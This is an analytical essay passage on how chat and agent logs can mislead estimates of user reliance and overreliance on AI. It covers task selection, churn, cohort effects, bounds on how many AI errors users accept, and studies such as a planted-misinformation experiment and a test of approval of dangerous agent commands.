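The share of thumbs-up ratings offers a rough check on this idea. It rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, so complaints did become a smaller part of the sample. If the only change was fewer thumbs-down ratings for ordinary failures, about 90 of every 100 ratings at the start would remain (75.7 ÷ 0.837), and a distortion rate of 5% would become about 5.5%. Between May and July 2025, around the time of the sharp increase, the thumbs-up share rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, which would lift a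 5% rate to about 5.1%. Fewer complaints therefore probably explain little of the summer's rise.

Other changes in who gives ratings could matter much more. For example, programmers might have stopped giving a thumbs-up to code that works, while people who felt comforted kept giving one. The thumbs-up share would barely change if both groups were equally satisfied. Checking for this shift would require comparing rated and unrated conversations from each month, and the unrated ones from 2024 are gone.

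Sharma and colleagues also asked whether subjects became more popular as their distortion rates rose, which might suggest that users like such conversations. The monthly correlation between the two was 0.92 for mental health and psychology, and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence about what users want, because any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations could arise even if users disliked distortion in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

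### Tasks that never enter a log

Adjusting for task mix can only rebalance the tasks that appear in the transcripts, and people tend to use AI where they expect it to help. For example, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use, and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that researchers spent only 27.6% of their time on it.

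In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how this selection affects an estimate. Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts by summarising the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which tasks had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for them without AI. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for time spent setting up the agent.

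To estimate the time people actually spent, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if the person was running several agents. Deng then divided the time without AI by the time with it to get a time-savings factor for each person on each day. The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

Deng treats the factor of 13 as a "soft upper bound" and thinks the true gain in productivity is much lower. If that is right, the person would need far fewer than 13 days to do a day's work without the agent, and the factor would overstate their dependence on it.

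One reason is task selection. The transcripts don't include meetings or any other work people did without Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with the agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the speedup over the whole day is 2.5 times rather than 4.

Another reason is task substitution, which means that people take on work they would not have done without AI. Staff told Deng that they would have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 out of eight code contributions that had human time estimates. Those contributions made up about 47% of the time that the person concerned was estimated to need without AI. Without the agent, much of that person's output would not exist, so they wouldn't spend weeks reproducing it all by hand. For the same reason, the research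 group Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time that AI saves software engineers as an upper bound.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code, so she writes four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a 33% speedup. Her new workload takes eight hours instead of the 12 it would have taken without AI, a 50% speedup. The increase in the value of her work should lie between the two. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 41%.

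The gap between the estimates widens as AI saves more time. If code that took five hours now takes one, the gain is 67% for the old workload, 124% in value and 200% for the new workload. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this ordering from a model in which people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps. Transcripts record only the new workload, and only the part that involved AI, so they tend to give the highest estimate.

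The judge's errors probably pushed the METR figures up as well. When Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones, the judge's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually longer. The staff's own guesses about their daily time savings were also all below the calculated figures. The bound is "soft" because someone might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though Deng doubts that these seven people did. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. The survey covered different people, and METR has doubts about its figures too, but those figures are nearer the bottom of Deng's range than the top.

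The same selection affects claims about reliance. Suppose a programmer accepts the agent's work in 95% of her Claude Code sessions. She might accept nearly anything it produces, or she might be good at choosing jobs it can do. The jobs she kept for herself would help distinguish these explanations, but they aren't in the log.

### Harder work in the same category

For tasks that appear in the logs, comparing people who do the same tasks can remove much of the distortion. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, so some of the original difference came from the tasks they chose. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that, even after adjusting for each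 country's mix of tasks, people in countries with more use per head used Claude more collaboratively and handed over fewer whole tasks.

Fixed weights can also come from a source other than earlier transcripts. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, took theirs from US employment. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of employment but accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between employment and a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, which other researchers had built partly from those conversations. They varied only the set of conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest Claude data and 0.22 points using the latest.

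Reweighting the conversations to match employment shrank the estimated relationship by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the overall workforce. Reweighting corrects for having too many programmers in the data, but not for which parts of their jobs they bring to the AI. Yin and Ogut point out that no representative source records how workers divide their time among such detailed tasks.

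The same limit applies to the invented chatbot figures. The whole-task rate for coding rose from 50% to 55%, which the formula counted as a within-task change. Suppose that coding consists of routine jobs, which people hand over completely 70% of the time, and hard jobs, which they hand over completely 20% of the time. If routine jobs grew from 60% to 70% of coding, the rate would rise from 50% to 55% even if people handled each kind of job as before. Conversely, if people bring harder work as the model improves, the rate for coding could stay flat even though they completely hand over a larger share of both kinds of job.

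METR raises a similar objection to an earlier estimate by Anthropic, which assumed that the time saved on requests to Claude applied to whole categories of work. Claude might make translating a particular paragraph into French five times faster. But if people mainly bring it the paragraphs it handles well, or translate things they would otherwise have left untranslated, the gain across all their translation could be far smaller, even when translation's share of the total is held constant.

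Adjusting for the mix of tasks can also hide the change that matters. Suppose people who used to ask friends about their relationships start asking a chatbot. Its logs will contain more conversations about relationships, and the formula will assign the resulting increase in reliance to the mix effect. An analyst who reports only the fixed-weight figure would miss a real change in how those people live. Publishing both the mix and within-task effects avoids this, but only evidence from outside the logs could show whether the extra conversations replaced conversations with friends or came from new users.

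Finer task categories help separate changes in users from a shift toward harder work, but only up to a point. Small categories have noisy rates, and systems such as Clio suppress these categories to protect privacy. Sorting tasks by difficulty also requires a model to judge difficulty from the transcript, and the transcript depends on how capable the AI was. A bug that took forty messages to fix in 2025 might take two in 2026, and a classifier given the shorter transcript could easily label the bug routine.

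## Accounting for users who leave and users who stay

Even if two sets of transcripts contain the same tasks, they may come from different people. Churn (users leaving a product) can create a trend on its own.

Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a chatbot in the same month. Half of them write clear requests and succeed in 60% of their sessions, and the other half succeed in 40%. Everyone has the same number of sessions, so the average success rate is 50%. People who get poor results are more likely to give up:

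| | Signed up | Still active after six months | Success rate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear requests | 500 | 450 (90%) | 60% |
| Unclear requests | 500 | 150 (30%) | 40% |
| Average success | 50% | 55% | |

Average success rises by 5 points although nobody has improved. An analyst would see the same gap by comparing the 600 people who stayed with 1,000 new sign-ups in a single week.

### How departures distort evidence about dependence

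A chatbot might have 1,000 users who are learning to program. Of these, 400 mostly want explanations and ask for a whole program in 20% of their sessions. The other 600 ask for one in 50% of theirs, so the overall rate is 38%. If the 400 learn enough to work alone and stop using the chatbot, the rate rises to 50%. The transcripts would suggest growing reliance, although the rate rose only because 400 people no longer needed the chatbot.

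Churn can also make reliance appear to fall. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 office workers hand whole tasks to an AI in 70% of their sessions and the rest do so in 20%, for an overall rate of 35%. The 300 send out too many bad answers, get into trouble and give up on AI. The rate drops to 20%, and it looks as though users have become more careful.

Rising use among people who stay is weak evidence for or against dependence. If the customer service worker sends twice as many messages in her second year, she may be losing a skill, or she may be receiving more complaints. People who find more uses for a product are also more likely to stay, so part of the growth in any sample of long-standing users comes from who stayed.

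### The "Learning curves" comparison

The success gap in *Learning curves*, between people who had joined at least six months earlier and everyone else, is a comparison by tenure, the time since a person signed up. Besides comparing people within tasks, Anthropic tried a third version with further adjustments:

| Comparison | Success gap in favour of longer-tenure users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
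| Within the same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The longer-tenure users were also 7 points more likely to use Claude for work. They went back and forth with it more and made fewer whole-task requests. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more, and it took this result as evidence against that idea.

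Anthropic thinks people may get better at using Claude through practice, but it gives two other possible explanations. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. There may also be survivorship bias, because the sample excludes people who signed up a year earlier and had since left. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported less cautiously that getting good results from AI is "a skill that improves with practice".

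Anthropic argues that its adjustments rule out simple alternative explanations, such as longer-tenure users bringing different tasks. But the adjustments do little to account for users who leave. In the invented example, both halves could bring identical tasks from the same country to the same model, and the 5-point gap would remain after every adjustment. Comparing people within tasks could also hide some real learning, since people may learn which tasks to bring.

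Claude also labelled which conversations succeeded, and a model's labels may partly reflect how clearly the user stated a goal. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini label whether users completed their main task. When they checked WildChat conversations labelled "incomplete", many users had no concrete task and had typed only something like "Hi". Two human raters agreed on completion for just 62% of the conversations they both checked. If Claude's labels have a similar weakness, experienced users could score higher by stating their goals more clearly, without getting better answers.

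Longer-tenure users hand over fewer whole tasks. This could be because reliance fades with experience, or because people who handed over everything tended to leave.

### Experience, sign-up date and calendar time

In a one-week sample, tenure and sign-up date give the same information. Everyone who joined Claude in early August 2025 had about six months' tenure in Anthropic's February sample, and nobody else did. If these users did better than those who joined in January, the cause could be their extra experience or the kind of people who joined in August. A larger sample from the same week wouldn't separate these two explanations.

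Following the same people over time removes the differences between cohorts, but the product changes while they gain experience. Suppose people who joined in January succeed in 50% of their sessions that month and 56% in July. People who join in July succeed in 54%. If the two groups of newcomers are equally skilled, a better model accounts for 4 points of the January group's rise and experience for the other 2. But if the July newcomers are less skilled and would have managed only 48% with January's model, the better model added 6 points and experience added nothing.

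More data can't separate the steady effects of experience, sign-up date and calendar date, because the calendar date is always the sign-up date plus the time since sign-up. Suppose success changes by *a* points for each month since sign-up, *b* for each month later that a person signed up, and *c* for each calendar month. Adding 1 to both *a* and *b* and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. Analysts therefore need something from outside the data, such as evidence that later sign-ups resemble earlier ones.

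Sudden changes are easier to interpret. A model release or another event is the likely cause if every cohort changes in the same week, while users' growing experience with the AI is more likely if the change comes in each cohort's third month.

Following individuals can still overturn a conclusion drawn from overall trends. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked 11,905 users of Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across all users, messages became about 1.5 times as complex, as measured by sentence length, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of conversations. Over an individual's history, however, complexity rose by only 6–10%, and most other habits barely changed. Most of the overall trend came from new users who arrived with different habits, rather than from existing users learning to use the chatbot for more demanding work.

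People who went on to use Copilot heavily wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than other users, even in their early conversations. This makes the early-adopter and survivorship explanations for Anthropic's success gap more plausible, although the Copilot data come from a different product and much weaker models. The averages could also hide opposite changes, since they might not move if half the users became more reliant and half became less so.

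*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into habits quickly. After about five sessions, regular users had two to four typical ways of phrasing a request, even though they kept bringing new tasks. But users began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A study that followed only individuals could mistake this response to a new model for the effect of experience.

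### Why ChatGPT cohorts became more active

The best-known cohort findings come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated histories. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and found that messages per user rose within sign-up cohorts, so the growth in ChatGPT's use did not come only from new users. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, attributes the rise to better models and to people discovering new uses.

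Growing dependence could produce the same rise. The three explanations differ in what else they predict:

- If better models were the cause, cohorts with different tenures should become more active at the same time, especially after releases.
- If people were finding new uses, each person should bring a wider range of tasks.
- If dependence were growing, people should find it harder to manage without ChatGPT. Message counts can't show this.

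More than one explanation could be true. A better model might lead someone to try new tasks, and she might then lose the ability to do them alone.

Later data from businesses support the first prediction. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total text generated by the product grew about sevenfold. Among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold. Use accelerated in every cohort at once in early 2026, which suggests that the cause was something affecting all customers rather than the usual growth after adoption.

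Churn can't explain the fourfold rise, because the rise is in the total for a fixed group of organisations, and an organisation that leaves can only lower that total. But the rise doesn't show that each employee relied on ChatGPT four times as much. Organisations may have given more employees access, and newer models may write longer answers.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives newer figures for individual users, based on a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

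The second figure is less informative than it appears, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can't fall. Someone might try ten kinds of task in her first month and add two more in each of the next five, reaching 20, even if she used only four kinds in each of those later months. Labelling errors also push the total up, since one mislabelled message can add a kind of task she never tried. Hicke and Tomlinson instead counted the tasks and subjects that people brought in each quarter of their time on Copilot. The number fell by roughly 10–30% between the first quarter and the last.

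The 50% rise in messages depends on how OpenAI counts people who stop using ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts them. It excludes people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, but others will have left later. Suppose that 40% of users had left by the sixth month, that they started out as active as everyone else, and that the 50% rise applies only to those who stayed. Messages per original user would then have fallen by 10% (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9).

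The sample also can't separate experience from calendar time. The data end on 31 May 2026, so only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months. The comparison therefore sets their use in autumn or early winter against their use in spring, when everyone had access to newer models.

### People with several products or accounts

A person whose account becomes inactive may still be using AI elsewhere. The data on ChatGPT Enterprise exclude personal accounts and other companies' products. An employee who switches from her own account to her employer's appears to have quit in one set of logs and to be a beginner in the other, even if she has years of experience.

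People can also disappear from the data by changing how they reach the same product. Epoch AI found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while weekly users grew roughly threefold. Epoch AI suggests that people may have moved to the phone app, which the web figures don't cover. Anyone who studied only the website could mistake such a move for declining interest.

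Identifying people is harder when they don't have to log in. Hicke and Tomlinson could identify Copilot users by a combination of logins and browser cookies. They treated anyone absent from the first three months of data as new, so a person returning after a four-month break would count as new.

For WildChat, the researchers had to rely on hashed IP addresses to tell users apart. To exclude shared networks, they dropped addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations, which removed 677,000 conversations. The filter was reasonable for their purpose, but it may have removed some of the heaviest individual users, who matter most in a study of dependence.

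### Repairing the comparison

The first step in accounting for users who leave is to define leaving. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), a study of Reddit newcomers, counted people as gone if they had posted nothing in at least the last 30 days of the data. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) instead checked each month separately, so a clinician could skip a month and still count as retained in the next. If a student stopped using a chatbot in June and returned in September, the Reddit rule would count her as gone if the data ended in August. The monthly rule would count her as absent for the summer and present again in the autumn.

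The Reddit researchers then used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long people stayed. It multiplies together the chances of staying through each period. If 80% of users stay through their first month and 90% of those stay through their second, 72% remain. Someone who joined six weeks before the data end counts toward the first figure but is not treated as having left in the second month. Publishing a curve like this for each cohort would at least show readers how many people had left before a trend appeared.

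#### Fixed panels and comparisons within users

A fixed panel contains only people who are active both before and after a change, so new arrivals can't affect it. Comparing each person with themselves also removes the effect of stable differences between people. In the opening example, this comparison would correctly show no change in any user's success.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise an elite skill, used this approach. Later cohorts showed more of a practice pattern that the study associates with AI. To check whether everyone was moving towards this pattern, the researchers followed 1,712 people who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. They did not, so a trend affecting everyone was an unlikely explanation. But the people who took up the skill after ChatGPT's release may have differed from earlier learners for reasons other than AI.

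Fixed panels still leave out people who quit. Suppose half of a product's users improve by 10 points, while the other half get worse by 10 points and leave. Everyone in the panel will have improved, although the average change across all users was zero.

#### Weighting and bounds

Weighting gives more influence to remaining users who resemble those who left. In the opening example, users with clear requests had a 90% chance of staying, so each one who remains receives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9. Users with unclear requests had a 30% chance, so each one who remains receives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3. The 450 remaining users with clear requests then represent 500 people, as do the 150 with unclear requests, and the average returns to 50%.

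To set these weights, analysts need early behaviour that predicts who will leave. One candidate is how varied the phrasing of a user's first requests is. Zhu and colleagues found that people with more varied phrasing tended to keep using the chatbot for longer. This correlation also shows that users don't leave at random.

Weighting fails when people leave for reasons that the early data don't capture. Suppose the 150 remaining users with unclear requests stayed because their success rate had risen from 40% to 50%, while the 350 who left would still be at 40% if they had continued. Weighting treats all 500 as having improved and gives an overall success rate of 55%, but the true figure would be 51.5%.

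Best-case and worst-case bounds can be calculated without guessing how users who left compare with those who stayed. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 original users would fail a test of unaided writing. It tests the 600 who are still active, and 120 fail. The overall failure rate is 12% if all 400 who left would pass, and 52% if they would all fail. The width of this range shows how much the answer depends on people the company hasn't tested.

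#### Exit surveys

The company can narrow the range by contacting people who left. It could ask why they stopped, whether they now use another AI product and how they do the work today, then offer them the same writing test. Suppose it invites a random 100 of the 400, and 60 take the test and six fail. Ignoring sampling error, between 6% and 46% of the people who left would fail, depending on how the other 40 would have done. The range for all 1,000 users then narrows to about 14–30%.

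*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people even if they had stopped using Character.AI, a companion app, and recorded their use as zero. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. Their answers made it possible to distinguish some people who had quit the app from people who had only dropped out of the study, but the other 743 did not answer again. The study recruited only people who had used the app for more than a month, and about half had used it for more than a year, so many people who disliked the app had probably quit before the study began.

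Surveys of current users can miss people who are leaving. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude over a few weeks. It found that those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their careers and felt that their skills were growing in value. But it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, to reduce noise in its measures of use. Someone who had noticed her skills declining and cut back to one session a week would probably have been excluded.

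## Judging claims of overreliance

To judge whether users overrely on its AI, a company needs to know how often they accept an output when it is wrong. Logs usually give only the overall acceptance rate, and most of what users accept is correct. The company could still lack the rate it needs even if it followed the same users through the same tasks without losing any of them.

### What an acceptance rate can show

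Suppose users accept 97 of every 100 changes that a coding agent proposes, and 3 of the 100 are wrong. The three rejected changes could be the three wrong ones, in which case users caught every error. But users could also have rejected three good changes because they disliked the style, and accepted every error.

If 10 of the 100 changes are wrong and users rejected only three changes in total, they accepted at least seven of the 10 errors, or 70%.

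The same reasoning works for any rates. Let *a* be the acceptance rate, *e* the error rate, *x* the share of wrong outputs that users accept and *y* the share of correct outputs that they accept. Then *a* = *ex* + (1 − *e*)*y*, which rearranges to

*x* = (*a* − (1 − *e*)*y*)/*e*

The logs don't reveal *y*, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting *y* = 1 gives the smallest possible *x*, and setting *y* = 0 gives the largest. Since *x* must also lie between 0 and 1,

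max(0, (*a* − 1 + *e*)/*e*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(1, *a*/*e*)

With an acceptance rate of 97%, the limits are:

| Error rate | Smallest share of errors accepted | Largest share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 20% | 85% | 100% |

The upper limit on the share of errors that users accept is 100% whenever the acceptance rate is at least as high as the error rate, which is true of almost any product people keep using. An acceptance rate can therefore show that users accept many errors, but it can almost never show that they catch them. A rising acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because it can result from the AI making fewer errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, the acceptance rate will rise from 90% to 97% even if users catch every error and accept everything else.

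A small difference in the error rate can greatly change the share of faulty responses that users must have accepted. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated from real ChatGPT traffic that 4.8% of responses from the model's "thinking" version contained a major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% from the main version. If users had accepted 97% of the responses from each version, they would have accepted at least 38% of the faulty responses from the thinking version and at least 74% of those from the main version. However, the average response also contained six or seven correct claims, so a user could have kept most of a faulty response and ignored the mistake.

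Analysts can sometimes narrow the possible range for the share of errors users accepted by separating easy tasks from hard ones. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and users reject 30 outputs overall, they could have accepted anywhere from 0% to 100% of the errors. But if all the errors were in 100 hard tasks, where users rejected only 21 outputs, then users accepted at least nine of the 30 errors, or 30%.

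Researchers can estimate what share of the AI's errors users accepted by having experts check a sample of outputs. Suppose users accepted 9,700 outputs and rejected 300. Experts check 200 of the accepted outputs and find four errors (2%), then check 100 of the rejected ones and find 40. That implies about 194 errors among the accepted outputs and 120 among the rejected ones, so users accepted roughly 62% of the errors. This estimate is rough because four errors in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. That uncertainty alone means the share of errors accepted could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The experts also need enough information to recognise an error, such as the refund policy in the customer service worker's case.

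In experiments, researchers decide when the AI is wrong, so they can directly measure how often people accept its errors. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty advice. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat in the first study followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. If users of a real product accepted 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a tenth of its answers were wrong, its logs would show that users accepted 89% of answers overall. An analyst who knew only that figure and the error rate could not rule out that users had rejected every wrong answer and accepted nearly all the correct ones.

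People working without the chatbot got only about 46% of the answers right. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, to about 31%. Many of the mistakes people made when the chatbot was wrong would therefore have happened anyway.

### Signs of acceptance in the text

Without error rates, analysts may look for signs that a user accepted an answer too easily. The customer service worker's conversation has several of them, since she asked no questions, typed "perfect" after nineteen seconds and left. But a careful user could produce every one of these signs:

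| Sign in the transcript | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| No follow-up question | The answer was complete, or the user knew enough to judge it |
| "Perfect" | The user read the answer and found nothing wrong |
| Copying the whole answer | The user edits it in another program |
| Quick approval | The user recognises a routine action, or can easily undo it |
| No request for sources | The user looked the claim up elsewhere, or the task involved no facts |

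People often check a chatbot's answers outside the chat, at least when they have a search tool at hand. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every question, and 63 never visited one. Someone reading only the chat logs could not have told these two groups apart. The researchers put a search button beside the chatbot, so participants may have checked more often than they would at home.

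But people can visit a web page without catching an error. The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy, although visits to other AI tools did. The number of messages they sent the chatbot was also not clearly related to whether they agreed with a wrong answer. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so a habit of accepting its answers could help or harm them.

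The same uncertainty affects studies of company logs. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used a model to look for 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, in 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, which would be a reason to worry. But it adds that factual precision may matter less for tasks such as designing an interface, and that people may be running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Of the 24 desirable behaviours on its full list, 13 take place outside the chat.

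Users may also never use work that they seem to accept. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in real use, found that only 59.4% of agents' code survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. Either the agent had rewritten the rest, typically after the user objected, or the user had discarded it. An analyst who counted each edit as accepted when the agent made it would overstate how much people relied on the agent. Still, committed code can contain bugs, and users can discard good code because they changed their minds.

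Long experience is another innocent explanation for quick acceptance. The customer service worker may have learned from handling two hundred complaints that the chatbot's drafts are sound. Learning how reliable an AI is seems to depend on finding out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of questions with an assistant instructed to argue for particular answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive in this condition.

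They also found little evidence that the assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, except when participants were already very confident in their own answers. The questions were hard (people in an earlier test got only 47% right), so the result may not apply to someone who knows her job well. Even so, the result means an analyst who wants to credit the customer service worker with good judgment should find out whether she hears about bad replies. If customers complain to a different department, she may have learned very little from two hundred emails.

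### An experiment with planted misinformation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for better signs of overreliance by also recording what people did outside the chat. They gave 77 participants a chatbot based on GPT-4, planted plausible errors in its answers, and instructed it to defend those errors if questioned. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, except the ranking task, which had two 15-minute rounds.

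| Task | Planted errors | Overreliance score | Usable logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A plausible but wrong ranking | How much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it | 62 |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that ended up in the summary | 70 |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong prices | Share of the 20 that ended up in the plan | 60 |

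For the ranking task, Liu and colleagues rescaled the results so that the participant whose ranking worsened most scored 1 and the one whose ranking worsened least, or improved most, scored 0. A participant could therefore score above 0 even if the errors did her no harm overall. For example, if changes in the average distance from the experts' ranking ranged from −1 to +4 places per item, a participant whose ranking was equally good with and without the chatbot would score 0.2.

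In the other two tasks, leaving out a false detail counts the same as noticing it. Someone who planned a trip with only three stops would have little room for 20 errors and could get a low score without doubting anything. Pasting in whole paragraphs also copies their errors, so some link between copying and high scores follows from how the researchers calculated the scores.

A browser extension logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The team divided these logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Of 154 groups, 54 passed tests of how consistently they matched overreliance scores in data held back for checking. Eighteen of these went with clearly high or low scores, and the researchers used them to describe five patterns:

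- In trip planning, high scorers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- In the summary and trip tasks, some low scorers began by reading the task page closely. None of the high-scoring groups showed this pattern.
- In the ranking task, high scorers kept switching back to the chatbot's answer as they placed each item. Low scorers read it and then ranked several items on their own.
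- In the summary task, high scorers scrolled quickly to a large area of the page and copied or pasted a long passage. Low scorers made small changes to particular words and sentences.
- In the ranking task, some high scorers paused for a long time, wrote a follow-up question and then accepted the chatbot's reply.

The last of these is the hardest to interpret from transcripts, because it involved questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", which an analyst would naturally take as evidence of critical thinking. One participant reported telling the chatbot why they disagreed and then being convinced by it. A classifier that counted every challenge as critical thinking would have rated some of the most misled participants as careful.

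However, this pattern came from only nine people, and the study's design made it more likely. The chatbot was unable to acknowledge its planted errors, so users could not correct them by asking it another question. A real model sometimes changes its answer when a user points out a mistake, and the same question might then have prevented overreliance.

Most of the other patterns would not appear in an ordinary transcript, which contains messages but not scrolling, time spent reading a task page, or edits made after pasting. A product might record clicks on its own copy button, but not whether the user then changed the text. Long gaps between messages would still show, though a gap could mean that the user was hesitating, checking a source or taking a break. Analysts could look for follow-up questions that end in acceptance, but they would still need to know whether the model's final answer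 was correct.

Even with complete mouse data, the patterns would not be a reliable way to judge individual behaviour. Each participant had one score per task, and every window of activity was given that score. The results therefore describe what people with high or low scores tended to do, but not what they were doing when they accepted a particular error. Liu and colleagues also note that time pressure, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce similar behaviour. They had set the time limit so that participants would need the chatbot to finish. They say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

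### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents leave a clearer record of what users accept, because they can ask for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

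That may be true, but the two rates aren't enough to show it. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who caught every dangerous command would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who caught none. The 97% also leaves out actions that users have told the agent to take without asking, and delegating those actions may be sensible.

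The rejected plans are equally hard to interpret. People can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. If a tenth of the plans were bad, users could have rejected all of the bad ones or none of them and still approved 61% of plans overall. A high rejection rate shows that people are willing to reject plans, but it doesn't show whether they reject the bad ones.

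Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew the command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The other 910 approved it, although the command never ran.

This is much better evidence of overreliance than the 97%, because it measures how people respond to a dangerous command. It suggests that a permission prompt is a weak safeguard when nearly all the other prompts are harmless. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Repeated approval may have dulled their attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who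 reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

The setting limits how far the result applies to ordinary programmers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned that a dangerous command could do little harm in a test environment. People seem to take more care when mistakes have consequences for them. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when participants were rewarded for accuracy, they relied less on AI advice, which was usually wrong, and overrode it more often. On the other hand, Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which could have made them more careful than usual.

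Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures in a product announcement explaining why Claude Code would by default stop asking for permission before each action, and evidence that people are bad at reviewing commands supports that decision. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but an independent study of programmers working on their own code would be more convincing.

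### The case for measuring overreliance in deployment

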